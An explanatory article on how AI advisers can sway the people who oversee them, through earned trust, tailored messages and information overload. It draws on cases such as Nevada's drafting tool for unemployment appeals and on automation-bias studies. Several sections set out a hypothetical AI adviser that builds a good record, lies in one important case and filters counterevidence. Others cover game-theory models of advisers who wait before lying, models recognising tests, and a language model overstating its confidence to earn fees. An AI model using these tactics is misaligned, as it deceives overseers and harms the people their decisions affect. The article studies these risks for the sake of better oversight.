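# How AI systems can sway the people who oversee them: trusted predictions, tailored messages and information overload

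## What counts as an AI system persuading its overseer

An overseer of an AI system is a person with the authority to check, approve, correct or stop what the system does or recommends, such as a doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis or an official who signs a machine-drafted decision. Overseers rarely have time to redo the work themselves, so they judge it partly from material the system supplies, which gives the system some influence over them. Researchers disagree about how strong this influence is and whether "persuasion" is always the right word for it.

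Nevada's unemployment agency offers a simple example. When someone appeals a benefits decision, a state employee acting as referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. In March 2026 the agency was about to hand the drafting to an AI tool run by Google. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool reviews the evidence from the hearing, checks the relevant state law and produces a ruling in about five minutes, and the referee must then approve it. An agency spokesperson said the human review would take 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, a case takes from 10 minutes to several hours.

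A referee who spends 20 minutes on a file that used to take three hours has not checked all of it. Google's contract required that state workers judge nine in ten rulings correct, and a tool that only just met that standard would give the referee one wrong draft in ten, without marking which. In trials on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and sometimes missed documents, though the agency's director said it had since fixed these faults. A missed document is harder to catch than a wrong citation because the draft gives the referee nothing to look up. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whom Okemwa quotes in *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*, argued that the promised time savings appear only if the review is "very cursory". The review also carries legal weight because, as Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) points out,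 a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

### The kinds of overseer

Caseworkers and clinicians take AI advice one case at a time and answer for each decision. Britain's Home Office gives asylum caseworkers a tool that summarises applicants' interviews. In April 2026 a minister told Parliament that staff cannot use it to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Caseworkers make the decision, but they base it partly on the summary. In the pilot, specialists checked every summary before caseworkers used it and withdrew the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, according to an earlier parliamentary answer on the same site. Of the users who worked with the remaining summaries, 23% were still not fully confident in them. The campaign group Open Rights Group says in its briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that the full rollout came in April 2026,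 and warns that the tool can leave out facts relevant to a decision. Some AI advice is much less detailed than a summary. Another Home Office tool applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends a next action, which staff accept or reject, according to a notice from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator.

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision. The person reviewing an agent's work often sees the finished product together with the agent's own account of how it did the work.

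Evaluators at AI companies judge a model before release by how it behaves in tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, it influences the evaluator's verdict without making any argument.

Regulators, boards and legislative committees mostly judge what other people submit to them, and they may not know that an AI system wrote part of it.

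### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, adapts its definitions from philosophy for use in experiments. Persuasion, the broadest term, covers any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a mental shortcut or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion falls outside all of these categories because it forcibly restricts a person's options. Nudging, which changes how a choice is presented, also falls outside them.

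Suppose the Nevada tool's draft recommends refusing a claim. If the draft sets out the testimony on both sides and the referee agrees after weighing it, that is rational persuasion. If the draft exploited the referee's fear of a reprimand, it would be manipulative even if every fact in it were true. If someone had set the tool up to get refusals approved, and it cited testimony that no witness gave, that would be deception.

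A draft that contains only true statements, all supporting the same conclusion, is harder to classify. The referee can test each statement but not what the draft leaves out. Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* explains that manipulation is usually distinguished from both coercion and rational persuasion, and discusses whether every influence that is neither of those counts as manipulation. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) suggests that perhaps no definition will capture the concept.

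Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to a person's reasoning, and it occurs even when the attempt to persuade them fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the resulting change is against that person's interests. This definition of outcome harm doesn't suit oversight well, because the outcome that matters there is usually what happens to someone other than the overseer. For example, a referee who signs a bad ruling may lose nothing, while the claimant loses the benefits.

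### Influence without intent

*Interpersonal Manipulation* notes, in discussing the philosopher Robert Noggle's account, that deceivers must depart from what they believe is true. Someone who sincerely passes on a falsehood is therefore not deceiving anyone. It is disputed whether AI systems have intentions in the relevant sense, but a system can influence a decision without them.

In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, was considering whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa. On 24 October, West Midlands Police gave the group a written report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United, which had never taken place. Senior officers had approved the report. According to Cooke's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory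 groups* (2026), a police interviewee told the chief inspector of constabulary that the claim came from a search with Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable twice told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the error had not come from AI, then wrote to correct himself. The committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, and found that the advisory group "failed to provide sufficient challenge" to the police evidence.

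The group decided on 16 October to exclude the fans. The invented match did not cause the ban, because it reached the group later, when members met again for what the chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The committee believes that some questionable claims in a police letter of 10 October also came from an AI search, but nobody has isolated their effect. Cooke put much of the blame on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing view. In August, the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), was still investigating the conduct of the former chief constable and four others.

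On a strict reading of the DeepMind definition, Copilot's mistake was not persuasion, because Copilot had no stake in the match and the mistake was not "directed at" changing anyone's mind. A looser reading is more useful for oversight. It counts any communication that changes what a person believes or does as persuasion, whether or not anyone intended the change.

### Three channels

Predictive credibility is the trust a source gains because its earlier predictions or advice proved correct. This trust is reasonable, since a referee who has checked forty drafts and found them sound has good evidence that the forty-first will be sound too. But the referee can't tell from that track record when a draft will be an exception. An overseer needs calibrated reliance, which means following advice more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. Skip Daly, a Nevada state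 senator, feared that the referees would gradually stop doing this. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," he told The Nevada Independent.

Tailoring means fitting a message to the known traits or views of its recipient. A system that has worked with one referee for a year could have a record of which drafts the referee sent back and why, and it could open its next draft with the considerations this referee tends to accept. A good clerk does much the same, but tailoring becomes a problem if the system learns what gets the referee to sign and focuses on that instead of what matters in the case. Experiments have produced conflicting estimates of how much tailoring adds to a message's effect.

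Information overload occurs when a person or body receives more material than they can examine well enough to make a decision, whether or not anyone intends it. In the Nevada project, the volume and complexity of appeals were often more than the available staff could keep up with, according to NASCIO (2025), the association of US state chief information officers. An overloaded overseer lets some material through unread and relies on summaries for some, so whoever or whatever writes the summaries chooses what the overseer sees. Overload can also occur within a single conversation, where researchers track claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims made, true or false.

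These channels can reinforce one another. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay from early 2026, describes a thought experiment in which a busy politician's AI adviser falsely accuses a longtime human aide of disloyalty. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about a bill, and the state then paid $40 million for emergency repairs, so the politician now takes its warnings more seriously. The AI knows the politician well enough to tailor the accusation. It also filters what the politician reads, and when asked for counterevidence, it provides the weakest available. The scenario has no data behind it, and it assumes a powerful AI that is trying to mislead and an office with no safeguards.

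Information overload can also sway a referee without any intent to mislead. A backlog leaves the referee less time for each draft, so the referee catches fewer errors. The tool's record then looks better because more of its errors go unnoticed, which seems to justify checking later drafts even more quickly.

### How researchers measure influence

The simplest measure of persuasion is how much people's opinions shift compared with a control group. Suppose 100 people discuss a policy with an AI system and their average support, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 40 to 52. Another 100 read a leaflet instead, and their average rises from 40 to 45. The conversation raised support by 7 points more than the leaflet did (12 minus 5). Without a control group, a researcher would attribute all 12 points to the system.

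Akbulut and colleagues used static information cards as their control and counted "flips", meaning people who crossed the midpoint to the side the AI was advocating. They reported the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If 30 people in 100 flip after talking to the AI and 20 in 100 flip after reading the cards, the odds ratio is about 1.7 (30/70 divided by 20/80), although flips are only 1.5 times as common with the AI.

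When a question has a correct answer, experimenters can count the people who start right and end up wrong. Suppose 200 reviewers judge a case alone and 120 get it right. All of them then see the same wrong recommendation, and 30 of the 120 switch to it, a rate of 25%. Dividing by all 200 would give 15%, which understates the effect because the other 80 were already wrong. The measure also needs a comparison group, since some people change their minds whenever they reconsider. If 5% of initially correct reviewers switch to a wrong answer after reconsidering without advice, the recommendation accounts for about 20 percentage points. Experimenters should also count the people who correct a mistake after seeing good advice, because otherwise an overseer who ignored all advice would get a perfect score.

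Actions are a stricter test of persuasion than stated views. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to sign petitions and to give up or stake part of a cash bonus, for causes and products that the participants believed were real. For an overseer, the relevant action is approval. In a test of this, 50 referees might receive a case file with a faulty AI draft, while 50 others receive the file alone. If 20 referees in the first group and 8 in the second issue the wrong ruling, the draft has raised the error rate by 24 percentage points (from 16% to 40%). That increase can include errors by referees who doubted the draft but signed it anyway because the queue was long. It can also include errors from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment.

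### From an average to one official

An average shift does not show how likely a particular person is to be swayed. The average is 5 points if everyone moves 5, but also if one person in ten moves 50 and the rest don't move. Suppose an official starts at 30 and will approve anything above 50. If everyone moves 5 points, the official ends at 35 and still refuses. If one person in ten moves 50, the official might end at 80 and approve, but the average does not show whether this official is among those who move.

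Volunteers are also a poor substitute for officials. The DeepMind participants came from crowd-working platforms. Results differed by country and topic, so Akbulut and colleagues warn against applying findings from one setting to another. An official has training, a legal duty and perhaps a superior who can reverse the decision, all of which ought to make persuasion harder. But an official's workload and months of mostly good advice from the same system may make persuasion easier, and a short online study does not reproduce those conditions.

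Even a low chance of wrong approval per decision adds up over many decisions. If a referee wrongly signs one in fifty faulty drafts, they would sign two in a hundred on average, and the chance of signing at least one of those hundred is about 87% if the cases are independent.

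## The view that a consistently useful AI adviser will be believed when it misleads

The early 2026 essay about a politician and a supposedly disloyal aide argues from incentives. An official who follows good advice gets better results than one who ignores it, so an adviser that is usually right gives the official a reason to keep listening. Officials also compete with one another, and the essay predicts that people who distrust very capable systems will work more slowly than those who trust them, and will lose out. By the time the AI accuses the aide, the politician has benefited many times from believing it, so the AI doesn't need much rhetorical skill to make the lie convincing.

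A lie from a consistently useful adviser also doesn't stand out. Suppose the adviser makes 200 surprising claims in a year and one is a deliberate lie. An office with time to check ten claims, picked at random, has a 5% chance of picking the lie. Checking the most suspicious claims first helps only if the lie looks more suspicious than the other 199, which are also surprising.

A doubtful politician would normally look for confirmation elsewhere, but the adviser filters that material too. A think-tank report and many emails from constituents seem to back the accusation that an aide is disloyal, but much of this material comes from AI. If six independent sources each tripled the odds that the aide was disloyal, together they would multiply the odds by 729 (3^6). If all six drew on the same adviser, together they would only triple the odds. A politician who can't trace the sources can't tell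 which calculation applies.

The author expects an AI to be able to convince people of claims somewhat outside what they would normally accept, but not of something like 1 + 1 = 3. The scenario also depends on the AI outperforming people at every job they can do remotely, and on rival AI systems colluding with it. The author grants that without collusion a rival system might expose the lie, but doubts that it would be in a position to notice, or that the politician would know which system to believe.

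Much of the argument still holds under the weaker assumptions that the adviser has a good record and at least one aim the official doesn't share, and that the official can't check everything. Human experts sometimes fit this description too, and people disagree about whether an AI adviser would have more sway than a human one.

### Earlier versions of the worry

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related pattern, which he called the "treacherous turn", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI whose aims differ from its makers' cooperates while it is weak, because misbehaving would get it shut down or changed. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it acts on its own aims. Early good behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the system will behave well later. The politician's adviser is in a weaker position than Bostrom's AI, which no longer needs anyone's trust when it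 drops the pretence. The adviser needs trust most when it lies, and its plan fails if the politician is sceptical that day.

In a 2021 online essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, AI safety researcher Beth Barnes suggested that persuasive AI might be dangerous in ways somewhat distinct from an AI seeking power for itself. On that view, the hidden aim could belong to a company or political movement that controls the adviser. Whose aim it is makes little difference to an official deciding whether to believe a particular claim.

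### What an adviser with its own agenda can credibly say

Economists studied advisers with their own agendas long before AI advisers became a concern. They began with cheap talk, which is communication that takes no money or effort to send and commits the sender to nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a single exchange between a sender who has information and a receiver who has to act on it, where both know how far their interests differ.

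Suppose a bridge needs repairs costing anywhere from 0 to $100 million, with every amount equally likely, and only the adviser knows the figure. The official wants to spend exactly what the bridge needs, and the adviser wants to spend $10 million more than that. If the official believed the adviser's figures, the adviser would report $30 million when the bridge needed $20 million. An official who expected this would subtract $10 million, the adviser would then add more, and exact figures would become meaningless.

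A vaguer report can still be believable. Suppose the adviser reports only whether the need is below or above 30, and the official spends the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. If the need is 20, the adviser wants 30 spent and truthfully reports "below", because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. If the need is exactly 30, the adviser wants 40, which is 25 away from both amounts, so the dividing line has to be at 30. If the adviser wanted to overspend by $25 million or more, the official couldn't trust even this crude report and would learn nothing from it.

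In the general result, too, the sender reports only which interval the truth falls in. Sobel and Crawford showed that more information can get through when the two sides' preferences are closer. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) explains that when their interests are directly opposed, the receiver should ignore the message. Any message that helped the receiver would hurt the sender, who would do better to send something uninformative.

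On this theory a known enemy could not mislead the politician, but Crawford points out that deception often succeeds in practice, even between outright enemies. Before D-Day the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans put too much of their defence at Calais while the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford has proposed a model in which some receivers take messages literally, and *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) describes how more sophisticated senders exploit them. The politician has more reason to believe the adviser than the Germans had to believe the Allies, because nothing so far has marked the adviser as an enemy.

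### Saving the lie

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an official who consults the same adviser repeatedly, which lets the adviser build a record of honesty. The official doesn't know whether the adviser is a friend, who wants what the official wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The matters vary in importance, and after each one the official finds out whether the advice was true. A friend always tells the truth, so one lie identifies an enemy. An enemy may therefore give good advice until a matter is important enough to be worth losing its credibility over.

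An invented example shows when an enemy should wait to mislead the official. Suppose it gains 1 unit by misleading the official in a routine case, loses 1 unit by helping in one, and gains nothing more once it is caught. An important case will come up after four routine ones. Lying now gains it 1 unit. Waiting loses it 4 units before it gains whatever the important case is worth, so it should wait if that case is worth more than 5 units and the official will still believe it. If the adviser's aims clash with the official's on only one matter, it loses much less by waiting, because it loses nothing by helping with everything else.

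The official can reason this way too. If every enemy waited for the important case, the official should be most suspicious then, and enemies would no longer gain by waiting. In the model's equilibrium, where each side's behaviour is the best reply to the other's, enemies therefore sometimes lie early and sometimes wait. This reasoning protects an official who knows which case is important and considers who would gain from lying in it. In laboratory versions of the game, people playing the official tend to be less wary in the important case than they should be according to the theory.

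*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) describes a board, perhaps of a trade union, that has to fill a post for each of five terms. One candidate is safe and worth 0.5 to the board every term. The other is worth 1 in a term when they follow the board's preferred policy and 0 when they don't. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the second candidate really shares its preferences. If there were only one term to fill, it would choose the safe candidate.

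Over five terms, the board does better to appoint the other candidate. A candidate who secretly prefers a different policy still follows the board's policy for the first three terms, because keeping the post is worth more to them than getting their preferred policy early. They depart from the board's policy half the time in the fourth term and always in the fifth. After three perfect terms, the board still puts the chance that the candidate shares its preference at one in three, because either kind of candidate would have behaved the same way. That estimate rises only after a good fourth term, to one in two.

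The board still does well, since on these numbers it can expect about 4.2 units over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. But it knows when the last term is, and it can switch back to the safe candidate. An official who doesn't know which case the adviser has been waiting for can't tell when to switch. The example also assumes that the board sees which policy the candidate follows each term. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), whose paper is about spies, summarise the broader literature similarly, saying that trust-building typically comes first, followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust.

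### When a lie looks like a mistake

Sobel's official can be sure that a false report came from an enemy, but in most real work, sincere advisers also make mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to financial insiders and market gurus whose private information is unreliable. When a forecast turns out wrong, the public can't tell whether the forecaster lied or was unlucky, so a dishonest forecaster can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

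A dishonest adviser can be slow to detect from its accuracy alone, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a sincere adviser is right 90% of the time. A dishonest one is equally able but deliberately gives a wrong answer in one case in twenty, chosen at random, so it is right 85.5% of the time. If an official started out thinking the two equally likely, they would have to check about 330 of the sincere adviser's answers, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it was sincere, and few officials check that many from any adviser. An adviser that lied only when it mattered most would be even harder to detect, because its overall accuracy would hardly change.

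An official who is sure that the adviser lied may still not punish it. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines a receiver's threat to stop listening to a sender after being fooled once. If both sides would gain from resuming their relationship, they can agree to do so, and a sender who expects this has less reason to fear the threat. The paper proves that this possibility leaves the receiver worse off than the best outcome that firm threats could support. A referee in Nevada who caught the drafting tool in a serious distortion might keep using it because it would still be the quickest way to get through the backlog.

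The economist Stephen Morris showed in *Political Correctness* (2001) that concern for reputation can also spoil a sincere adviser's advice. Suppose officials suspect that some advisers are biased towards approving projects. A sincere adviser who thinks a project should go ahead may recommend against it to avoid looking biased. If the adviser cares enough about reputation compared with the decision at hand, the officials learn nothing from the advice. So a record of recommendations that look independent doesn't prove that an adviser has been candid.

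### Ability and sincerity

A good record does tell an official something, and Bayes' rule shows how much. The rule compares how likely the record would be under each explanation of it. Suppose an adviser has given 20 answers and 18 were right. An official who wants to know whether the adviser is 90% accurate or only 60% accurate can calculate:

(0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²) ÷ (0.6¹⁸ × 0.4²) ≈ 92

The more accurate adviser is about 92 times as likely to produce this record. If the official thought the two equally likely beforehand, the chance that the adviser is 90% accurate is now about 99%. This assumes that the answers are independent and that the 20 questions are typical of the ones to come.

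Suppose two advisers are both 90% accurate in ordinary cases, but one is sincere and the other plans to lie in a single important case that hasn't come up yet. Both are equally likely to get 18 out of 20 ordinary answers right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1. An official who initially thought that one accurate adviser in a hundred planned such a lie should still think so after 20 ordinary answers or 2,000.

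A good record can even raise the probability that an adviser has a hidden aim. Suppose 5% of highly accurate advisers have one and no mediocre advisers do, perhaps because a mediocre adviser couldn't conceal it. If the official initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to be highly accurate or mediocre, the chance of a hidden aim is 2.5%. After 18 right answers out of 20, it rises to about 4.9%, because the official is now almost sure that the adviser is highly accurate. The official may still be right to rely on it more, since 99 good decisions can be worth more than one bad one, depending on how bad that one is.

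*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent whose honesty and ability are separate unknowns to its user. The user can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent reports high or low confidence before she decides. An honest agent reports its real chance of success, while a strategic one tries to earn fees. A single report can move her beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability in opposite directions. For example, an agent that admits low confidence may look more honest but less able.

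Consistently honest reporting isn't an equilibrium in this model. If the user believed the agent was honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic agent could then exaggerate its chances on a hard task without looking dishonest. The user also sees how the agent performs only when she hires it, so an agent that expects to fail can sometimes protect its reputation by reporting low confidence and letting her do the task herself.

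Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculated that its reporting eliminated 68% of the gains users could have had from delegating. Most of that loss (71%) came from information missing from the reports, so even a user who knew exactly how the agent behaved couldn't recover it. Because the experimenters supplied the incentive, the result doesn't establish how often models in ordinary use face a similar one. The agent's incentive was also to earn fees, not to sway a single important decision.

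### The stockbroker's letters

An adviser can also build a perfect record without any ability. In a well-known parable, a stockbroker writes to 1,024 people about a share, telling half of them that it will rise that week and half that it will fall. The following week the broker writes only to the 512 people who got the correct prediction, and splits them the same way. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row, and the broker offers to manage that person's savings.

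The evidence looks overwhelming to the person with the ten letters. Someone guessing would get all ten predictions right only once in 1,024 attempts. A forecaster who was right 90% of the time would do so in about 35% of attempts, which makes ten correct predictions 357 times as likely with that skill as with guesswork. But hardly anyone can predict share prices that well. If one in a thousand brokers who send such letters could, and the rest were running the scheme, the chance that this broker was skilled would be only about 26%. The recipient could find out faster by checking what the broker told the other 1,023 people.

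The parable involves a swindler, but chance can mislead overseers in a similar way. Imagine 1,000 referees who each check ten drafts from a tool that gets nine in ten right. About 349 of them will find no errors, and that first-hand experience may well make them the tool's strongest defenders. If the referees pooled their results, they would find about 1,000 faulty drafts among the 10,000. This would correct a mistaken view of the tool's accuracy, but it wouldn't show whether the tool will deliberately mislead them later.

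### When a record does reveal aims

An adviser's record is evidence about its aims when a dishonest adviser would probably have behaved differently. In Salonen and Wiberg's example, the fourth term was informative because it was the first in which a disguised candidate might break ranks. When a referee suspects a drafting tool of favouring employers, a hundred correct drafts on missed filing deadlines are weak evidence against this if the bias wouldn't affect such cases. Correct drafts in ten close cases where the employer's word stood against the worker's would be stronger evidence, though a tool waiting for one very large employer's appeal could get those right as well.

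Checked answers are better evidence of an adviser's honesty when the adviser can't tell which cases are important or which ones someone will check. Suppose a dishonest adviser has to lie in one of every fifty answers, chosen at random, while an honest adviser never gives a false answer, and a check always finds a lie. After about 150 checked answers with no lies, the odds that the adviser is honest have risen by a factor of 20. If a dishonest adviser can recognise the one case that matters and lie only then, the same 150 answers may not change the odds at all.

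An official can also start with small matters and raise the stakes gradually. An impatient adviser may then lie early, when a lie does little harm. The method works poorly when one decision matters far more than everything before it, because a patient adviser will wait until then to lie. It also takes time, and an office that brought in an AI tool to clear a backlog may be reluctant to spend months giving it easy work.

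Checking an adviser's record also requires finding out what was true. Sobel's official always finds out, but a referee who wrongly refuses a claim may never learn of the mistake unless the claimant appeals again. A record of only true statements doesn't rule out deception by omission either. In the 2019 article, Sobel counts a message as deceptive if it leaves the listener further from the truth than another available message would have, and a partial truth can do that.

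Before an important case arrives, developers can test copies of an AI adviser on a staged version of it as many times as they like, which nobody can do with a human adviser. A system that is saving a lie for the real case might tell it in the staged one, but only if it doesn't recognise the test. Models increasingly do recognise tests.

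## The view that people defer to machines without being persuaded

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, think oversight often fails even without an adviser that earns an official's trust in order to exploit it. They argue that people who supervise a mostly reliable system miss its errors because they have little to do, lose practice at the underlying work, and usually have something else that needs their attention. A Nevada referee could sign a faulty draft without finding it convincing, or without thinking about it much at all. If this view is right, overseers would let errors through even if every AI system were honest.

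### Why supervising a reliable machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft in which computers had taken over routine control. Engineers automate a job because a machine does it better than people do, then ask people to check that the machine is doing it properly, which can be harder than the original job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) quotes Bainbridge's description of the overseer's job as "an impossible task".

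Automation also takes away the practice supervisors need. A referee who writes every ruling learns where evidence tends to be thin and which rules are easy to misapply. After two years of approving drafts, the referee will have forgotten some of this, and a colleague who joined after the tool arrived may never have learned it. Errors also become rare, and Bainbridge cited laboratory research suggesting that even motivated people can't keep up an effective watch for rare events beyond about half an hour.

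The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier distinguished two kinds of mistake that result from this deference. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, a drafting tool that normally warns the referee about missing documents fails to flag one, and the referee doesn't notice the gap. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, the tool cites a repealed rule, and the referee signs even though the current rule is in the file.

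In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, along with other indicators that were always right. These participants missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed some of its wrong recommendations even though the indicators and their own training contradicted them. They did worse on the monitoring task than people who had no aid.

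Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed this research in 2010, traced both kinds of error to attention. People with several tasks move their attention away from whatever seems to be going well, as a reliable machine nearly always does. This is usually sensible, which may be why it is hard to stop. They found the errors among experts as well as novices, and Green cites their finding that the errors persist after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. People can also look at contradicting evidence without taking it in, so a log showing that a referee opened the file doesn't prove they checked it. Researchers who study chatbots have begun to write about "cognitive surrender", a similar habit of adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

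An error of omission is hard to call persuasion, because the machine communicated nothing. An error of commission counts as persuasion in the loose sense, which requires no intent, but the content of the message may have mattered very little. The referee might have signed a badly argued draft just as readily. An experimenter could test this by giving some referees a bare recommendation and others the same recommendation with reasons. If both groups approved it equally often, the reasons made no difference.

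### Specialists who receive wrong advice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 professionals who examine tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with a working AI system's prediction on the screen. To measure automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for a common type of DNA test.

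In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI followed a wrong prediction to the wrong side of the threshold. In 29 estimates, a correct prediction led an expert to fix a mistake. Following the AI therefore caused nine more errors on the threshold question than it fixed. The experts' average distance from the true percentage still fell from about 14 points to 12, which shows that estimates can improve on average without improving decisions near a cut-off.

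The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so experts must have given way more than 7% of the time when it was wrong. But nobody estimated the images a second time without AI. Pathologists often disagree with one another about tumour percentages, and an expert who said 27% in the first round might have said 23% in the second without any help. Some of the 38 reversals may therefore have had nothing to do with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier studies in other medical fields that found rates between 6% and 11% on the same measure.

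Wrong advice seems to have had a much larger effect in a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though the system was simulated. To establish the system's credibility, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

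These gaps probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. They compare wrong suggestions with right ones, which presumably helped, so an unaided radiologist might have scored somewhere in between. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes an unaided comparison, in which nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, 19 of inexperienced readers' 30 ratings were "unremarkable" without AI, but only 7 of 30 were with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both times. With so few readers, one unusually trusting or stubborn person could have changed these figures a lot.

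Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar divide among 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty). The residents read 15 written reports of invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and chose what to do next. Those in their first three years chose correctly 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In the cancer cases, their correct choices fell from 23 of 25 to 12 of 25. Accuracy barely changed among residents in their last two years (90.7% and 89.3%), who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology. But the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and a subtler error might have misled the senior residents too.

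Experience reduced the effect in all of these studies but did not eliminate it among the mammogram readers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias had used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Three studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of the bias, and four others with experts found none. If Bainbridge was right about practice, the protection that experience gives may fade, because today's senior radiologists learned to read scans mostly without AI and their successors may not.

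Findings on time pressure conflict as well. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Experts made 19 wrong reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but their estimates in those reversals were on average 28 points from the truth with the countdown and 19 points without it. They also moved further towards the AI's predictions in general when hurried. People relied more on automation under time pressure in some earlier experiments and less in others. A countdown also differs from a backlog, which can wear a person down for months.

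### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and judge whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the researchers then showed them a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

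In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, members of the public followed its advice to switch to a wrong answer in 9% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. The advice was right in about half of the trials in these rounds, so the rates when it was wrong were about twice as high. After statistical adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimated rates for wrong advice were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

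Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets may instead have been better at the task. In practice rounds without time pressure, they were right 77% of the time. The public was right 52% of the time, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure ability only roughly. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

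The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told that it was still undergoing testing (4.6%). Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an AI adviser than for a human analyst.

### When objecting takes effort

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correction takes extra work. For the experiment, described in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and planted the errors. Half of the workers only had to mark a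 wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to find and enter the correct figure.

Participants who had to supply the right figure objected less often and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Whether this trade is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A Nevada referee who has to write a new ruling after rejecting a draft has a similar reason not to object. A needless rewrite might take the referee an hour, while a missed error could leave a claimant without their benefits.

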